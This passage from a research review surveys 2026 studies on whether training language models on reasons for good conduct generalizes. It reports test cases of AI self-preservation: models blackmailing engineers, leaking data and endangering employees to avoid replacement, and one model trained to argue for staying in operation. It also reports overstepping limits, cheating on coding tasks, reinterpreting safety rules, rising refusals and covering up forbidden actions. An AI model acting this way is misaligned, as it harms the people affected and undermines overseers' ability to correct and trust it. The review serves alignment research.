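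Rewarding the reasons as well as the choice also improved judgements. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of two reward models scored 82.0% with both rewards and 75.7% when rewarded for the choice alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect small errors and ignore differences in style, the scores were 87.1% and 84.9% respectively. Another language model scored 69% on creative writing when trained using the version that had learned from reasons, compared with 62% using the other version.

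These benchmarks come from different sources than the training data, so the gains are encouraging evidence of transfer. But the study did not include random or mismatched reasons as a control, and some of the improvement may come from finer feedback rather than from the human content of the reasons. The training method compares several attempts at the same judgement. If all of them make the right choice, they get the same score when only the choice is rewarded, but rewarding the reasons can still separate them.

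Agreement with human reasons also measures plausibility. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model's reasons but not its choices, the model learned to make choices that contradicted its reasons. Its stated reasons could evidently improve without controlling its choices, much as training can improve a text classifier's attention map without changing which words determine the answer.

### Shortcuts inside valid traces

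Valid reasoning traces can also contain spurious cues. Every iGSM problem asks for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model can learn to keep calculating until the chain ends. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by changing the question to ask about an earlier quantity. The model usually still answered correctly, but it included unnecessary steps more often. In problems with many irrelevant quantities, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

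Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, planted stronger cues. Their models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The steps in this example give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. One model had the whole trace in its context as it worked. The other solved each part in a separate context containing only that part, then returned the result. Both had the same architecture and were trained on the same correct steps.

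In each training set, a planted cue in the trace always indicated the final answer. For example, an inner step might always return the same value as the whole expression, so the model could copy it. This link did not hold in the test expressions. The table shows accuracy on them and how often the model with the full trace gave the answer the cue suggested.

| Planted cue | Full trace, accuracy | Full trace, followed cue | Separate parts, accuracy |
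|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an inner step | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number inside an inner step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Combination of results near the answer | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Results weighted by position | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The model with the full trace scored at least 99.7% on in-distribution tests in every case, but its wrong answers on the test expressions mostly followed the planted cue. Training on correct steps did not stop the model from using the shortcut, which also fit every training example.

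Yang and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias. In their theory, learning selects the shortest rule that fits the training data, and that rule may be a shortcut. They prove that if the selected rule is shorter than any rule that uses only the relevant part, the model must handle some part correctly within a training trace but get it wrong when given that part alone.

Separate contexts also helped with longer problems when there was no planted cue. On traces between 1.5 and 2 times the maximum training length, accuracy was 99.6% with separate parts and 14.2% with the full trace. On traces more than five times that length, accuracy fell to 76.4% and 9.7%, partly because some individual parts were longer than any in training.

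Solving the parts of a problem separately works like a mask, because it hides text that should not affect the answer. The problem must therefore be divisible into parts that each contain everything needed to solve them. Brackets divide a nested expression this way, but a legal argument or a medical history usually has no equivalent.

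## Training language models on the reasons for good conduct

Developers want language models to behave well in situations nobody anticipated, but they can only train on a limited set of examples. Suppose in every training conversation about business, the model refuses to help a company mislead its customers. The model could learn that deception is wrong, or it could learn to take the customer's side. Both principles fit every example, but they lead to different behavior when a customer wants help deceiving the company.

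Anthropic trains its Claude language models using *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Developers usually train a model on such a document by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate conversations where an assistant follows its principles. These conversations show what the assistant should do but not necessarily why. Several studies from 2026 tested whether adding the reasons makes good conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations.

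### Two values from the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* with training conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as for cream cheese over Brie. Someone could prefer the favored cheeses because they are affordable, because they are American, or simply because of their taste.

The team wrote two specifications that justified the same preferences, one by the value of affordable things and the other by a preference for American culture. They generated many documents discussing each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. They call the training on documents midtraining because it comes after a model's general training on text and before its fine-tuning.

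The first model came to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the documents. Both models received reasons, and only the content of those reasons differed, a control that many of the earlier experiments lacked.

The documents also described each value directly, so they might have produced the result without the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing those conversations with general instruction data. The resulting models showed the intended value less strongly, so the cheese conversations contributed too.

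Bayes' rule shows how documents and examples could work together. Suppose that, given the documents, there is a 45% chance that the assistant prefers affordable things, a 5% chance that it prefers American things and a 50% chance that it has neither preference. The assistant is then trained on ten examples of cheese choices, each of which has probability 0.9 under either preference and 0.5 under neither. The probabilities become about 90% for affordability, 10% for America and less than 1% for neither. Affordability is still nine times as likely as America, as it was given the documents alone, and more examples of this kind would not change that ratio.

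Nothing in the method favours the better of two values. It teaches whichever one the documents give as the reason.

### Harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues then tried midtraining on a safety problem. In their tests, a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single question and answer, so the tests were far out-of-distribution.

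The specification for this experiment explained why a model should accept being replaced. It argued that fear of termination can distort judgement, and that a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The table shows how often two open models took harmful actions. The middle column shows a baseline without midtraining, fine-tuned on conversations that included reasoning traces. This baseline follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about a written safety policy before answering.

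| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with reasoning traces | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining made a large difference for the older model, Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the harmful behaviour.

The advantage of midtraining also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a similar rate of harmful actions, not counting the midtraining documents. With the most data, Qwen3 fine-tuned on reasoning traces came close to zero harmful actions with or without midtraining, so the two methods could no longer be distinguished on these tests.

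In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) retested the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released. The average rate of harmful actions was 4.3% with midtraining and 12.3% without it. All of the improvement came from the scenario about leaking data, where the rate fell from 20% to 0%. In a scenario where the model could cause an employee's death, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. The comparison used one trained model of each kind, so the rise may be partly chance, but the results clearly differed between the two scenarios.

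### Explained rules and more detailed rules

The baselines in the table had no midtraining at all. Midtraining could therefore have helped by giving the models more text about good conduct, whether or not that text contained reasons. Li and colleagues' comparison of three specifications is more informative. All three had the same five core rules:

- The first stated the rules without further explanation.
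- The second explained the values behind each rule.
- The third divided each rule into many detailed subrules, and was as long as the second.

The team used equal amounts of training data for each specification. Advocates of explanation expect a model that understands a rule's purpose to work out what to do in cases the rule does not cover. Advocates of detailed rules reply that values are too vague to constrain behaviour and that adding rules would cover more cases.

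Adding explanations or subrules reduced harmful actions compared with the plain rules. Explanations may therefore help partly because, like subrules, they give more detail about the intended conduct.

Explanations did better on one problem, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule is plausibly harder to reinterpret this way when its purpose is stated, but these figures describe what the models wrote in their reasoning, which may not be what determined their actions.

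### Good actions with and without ethical reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. In three tests with fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The team first generated scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. They made a second dataset by giving the assistant extra instructions while it wrote. In the most effective version, they told it to think about the role of AI in society, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which were more likely to discuss ethics than those in the first dataset.

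Finally, they made a much less similar dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises them. In one conversation, the engineer responsible for a power grid's computer security asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to the grid's own staff and perhaps its regulators, and suggests how they could respond faster without giving up oversight.

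| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens instead of about 30 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good actions helped less than their close resemblance to the tests would suggest. The advice data, in which the assistant itself never faced a dilemma, worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the tests.

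Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. The model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like data. The researchers report that direct training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the audit, so a developer who relied only on the tests would have thought the problem was solved. The same thing seems to have happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included the test-like scenarios and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests. The two Claude models differed in many other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models is better evidence.

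### Reasons, quality or variety

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training responses matter more than the actions. Their first comparison supports this only in part, because the transcripts written without extra instructions sometimes also contained reasons. In one of these, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In a transcript written with the instructions, the assistant considers whether changing performance data would falsify records, objects that the test of its performance is unfair, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. This response has more ethical reasoning but also a better plan, so the experiment changed both the reasons and the actions.

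The team made a second comparison using the advice data. Claude wrote the users' questions and improved them, then answered each one under instructions to follow the constitution. It then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped improving the questions, misbehaviour on the tests rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When the team skipped the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training.

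Advice about dilemmas and varied questions were therefore not enough, and something in the rewritten answers made the difference. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the recommendations and the tone, so the result is strong evidence that the quality of responses matters but weaker evidence that the reasons do. A more decisive test would keep each recommendation but replace its ethical reasons with equally well-written reasons of another kind.

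More varied training data can help even without added reasons. In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model to handle harmful requests. They gave some of the training conversations more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for answering the requests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell slightly but significantly faster than with the original conversations. The tests required models to use tools, so the new conversations may have helped because they were more like the tests.

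"Reasons" here means the explanation that the assistant gives the user, because the team had switched off the models' private reasoning. After training on advice, a model that had a chance to blackmail an engineer considered five options and rejected blackmail as manipulative. A model with the right reasons would write this, but a written explanation can differ from the actual reasons for a model's choice.

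### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who follow it. The stories narrate a character's decisions, so they can show the reasons for an action as well as the action. None of them was specifically about blackmail. A large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and larger collections worked better than smaller ones.

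The team are unsure which part of the stories matters. They wrote many of the stories to portray good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well. The models also didn't fully adopt what they were trained on. Their answers about what Claude thinks differed from their answers about what they themselves think.

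A similar experiment at OpenAI had a much less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training on about 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI chooses between a good and a bad action. Each document gives the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action. One model was trained on documents where the AI chose well, another on documents where it chose badly, and a third was not trained on these documents. All three were about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

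On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked as expected. The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, the model trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. Training on documents about bad behaviour gave a better result than training on documents about good behaviour on one test of concern for human well-being, but a worse one on blackmail.

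The documents about bad behaviour served as a control, like the random annotations in the experiments on images. If opposite lessons lead to similar gains, the content of the lessons did not produce those gains. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made AI misbehaviour more prominent, which could make it easier for a model to learn good conduct later.

These results don't directly contradict the Anthropic experiments. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models were not trained on examples of good conduct after the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples worked much better together than separately. Unlike Anthropic's documents, OpenAI's also described fictional AIs in general and did not explain the principles the model itself was supposed to follow.

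### A stated reason and an irrelevant sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy studied the effect of reasons under simpler conditions by teaching a small model, Qwen3-4B, a formatting habit. They trained it on 150 mathematics problems whose final answers were boxed, then asked it for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to mathematics. A model that had learned to box answers in general would box these too.

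In some versions of the training data, every answer began with the same extra sentence. The table shows how often the model boxed its answers to questions outside mathematics.

| Opening sentence in training | Answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| This question is one of a larger set of problems | 62.5% |
| The assistant always puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
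| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The sentence about a larger set of problems does not mention boxes, but it produced 52 of the 84 percentage points gained from stating the habit. Someone comparing only the first two rows would have attributed the whole gain to the content of the reason.

De la Fuente and Conmy do not know why the irrelevant sentences helped. They suggest that the most effective one, about boxing, may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. That could explain why it worked much better than the others, but not why they all had some effect. Unlike in the experiments with random image regions, the content mattered, since only the boxing sentence made the habit nearly universal.

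The sentence in which the model says it always boxes its answers is also a very thin reason, because it states a policy without explaining what boxing is good for. It may work simply because boxing the answer is the natural way to continue after writing that sentence. Two checks show that the effect is fairly robust. The habit transferred in 97.4% of cases when the model received no direct training on the boxed answers themselves. In another small model, it transferred in 95.6% of cases when the sentence could appear anywhere among the first five sentences of a response.

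De la Fuente and Conmy used fuller reasons in an experiment on animal welfare. For each question, they generated two answers that made the same recommendation for different reasons. One user asked whether there was any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outside. Both answers recommended moving it, one partly because the spider might have morally relevant experiences, and the other because killing it makes a mess. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on practical ones.

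This comes close to the test missing from the advice data, because the recommendations stayed the same. But the measure was how much concern for animals a response expressed, and only the first model was trained on answers that expressed any. The result shows that a way of talking about animals transferred to new questions, but not that the model would act differently when an animal's interests conflicted with a user's.

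The same method can strengthen bad conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on answers arguing that it should stay in operation, then tested it in simulated conversations about shutting down or replacing it. The version trained on the most explicit reasons resisted most. As a university's help-desk assistant, it kept recommending that the university leave it running during a change of systems, though the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note.

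### Erasure by later training

Models often receive further training after they have learned good conduct, and this training may undo what they learned. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models, one fine-tuned with midtraining and one without. They trained both further on ordinary, harmless questions and Qwen3's answers to them.

At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model with midtraining had lost 39%. If the original training had cut the rate of harmful actions from 45% to 5%, the rate would rise back to 40% without midtraining and 21% with it. The further training did not reward harmful behaviour or contain any mention of it.

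This is some of the best evidence that teaching principles first makes good conduct more durable, but it comes from a single run of each model. It also shows that a model can lose much of its good conduct whether or not it was taught principles first. Developers could easily miss this loss because the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose during the same training.

Those scores could rise because the original fine-tuning had lowered them. The untrained model answered about 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for the model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned without midtraining. De la Fuente and Conmy attribute the drop largely to the training responses, which Claude had written. Imitating another model's reasoning seems to disrupt a model's own. When they mixed about 3,000 of Qwen3's own answers to general questions into the fine-tuning data, the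 GPQA score was 69% and the rate of harmful actions was 4%. Adding such answers only after the fine-tuning also restored the GPQA score, but it raised the rate of harmful actions to 41%, roughly the same as the untrained model's.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test than training on unrelated tasks.

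### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI obtained broad improvements without training on documents about principles. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded responses that showed traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user doubts the existence of a medical study that the assistant cited earlier. A good response withdraws the claim, avoids inventing another citation and says how strong the remaining evidence is.

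This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. The tests covered deception, cheating on coding tasks and health advice, among other subjects. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Many of the tests measured something close to the trained traits, so the team also tried a stricter version in which all the new conversations were about health. The model trained on these conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve without cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

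The most important control used the same conversations as the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. The conversations alone therefore did not produce the gains. Part of the effect may still come from more detailed feedback, as with the reward models trained on human reasons.

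Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for good conduct but did not train it on explanations of why that conduct is good. Their results suggest that a model can learn widely applicable good conduct without such explanations if the situations are varied and the grading is careful. They did not compare their method with training on reasons, so adding explanations might have helped further.

Some of the improvement could reflect caution or an ability to recognise tests. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only cases where neither model refused. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of those, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, so the average on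 the other 37 must have been about 11.5. The model may have gained more on those 37 because it recognised artificial tests, though the tests also measured different things.

The trained model was also more resistant to later harmful training. After further training on bad medical advice, its scores on three general tests of conduct fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The team acknowledge that any reinforcement learning might have offered some protection.

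### Whether the gains reach far enough

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

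Lindsey's assessment is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it draws on experience with much newer models than those in the Anthropic studies. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not try. Lindsey's assessment fits their finding that training on test-like scenarios suppressed misbehaviour in the tests but not in the broader audit.

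It is harder to reconcile with the improvements on dozens of tests at OpenAI, but training can transfer widely and still leave a model far from reliable. Training on conversations about health made OpenAI's model much less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, but its score for avoiding cheating was still only 40%.
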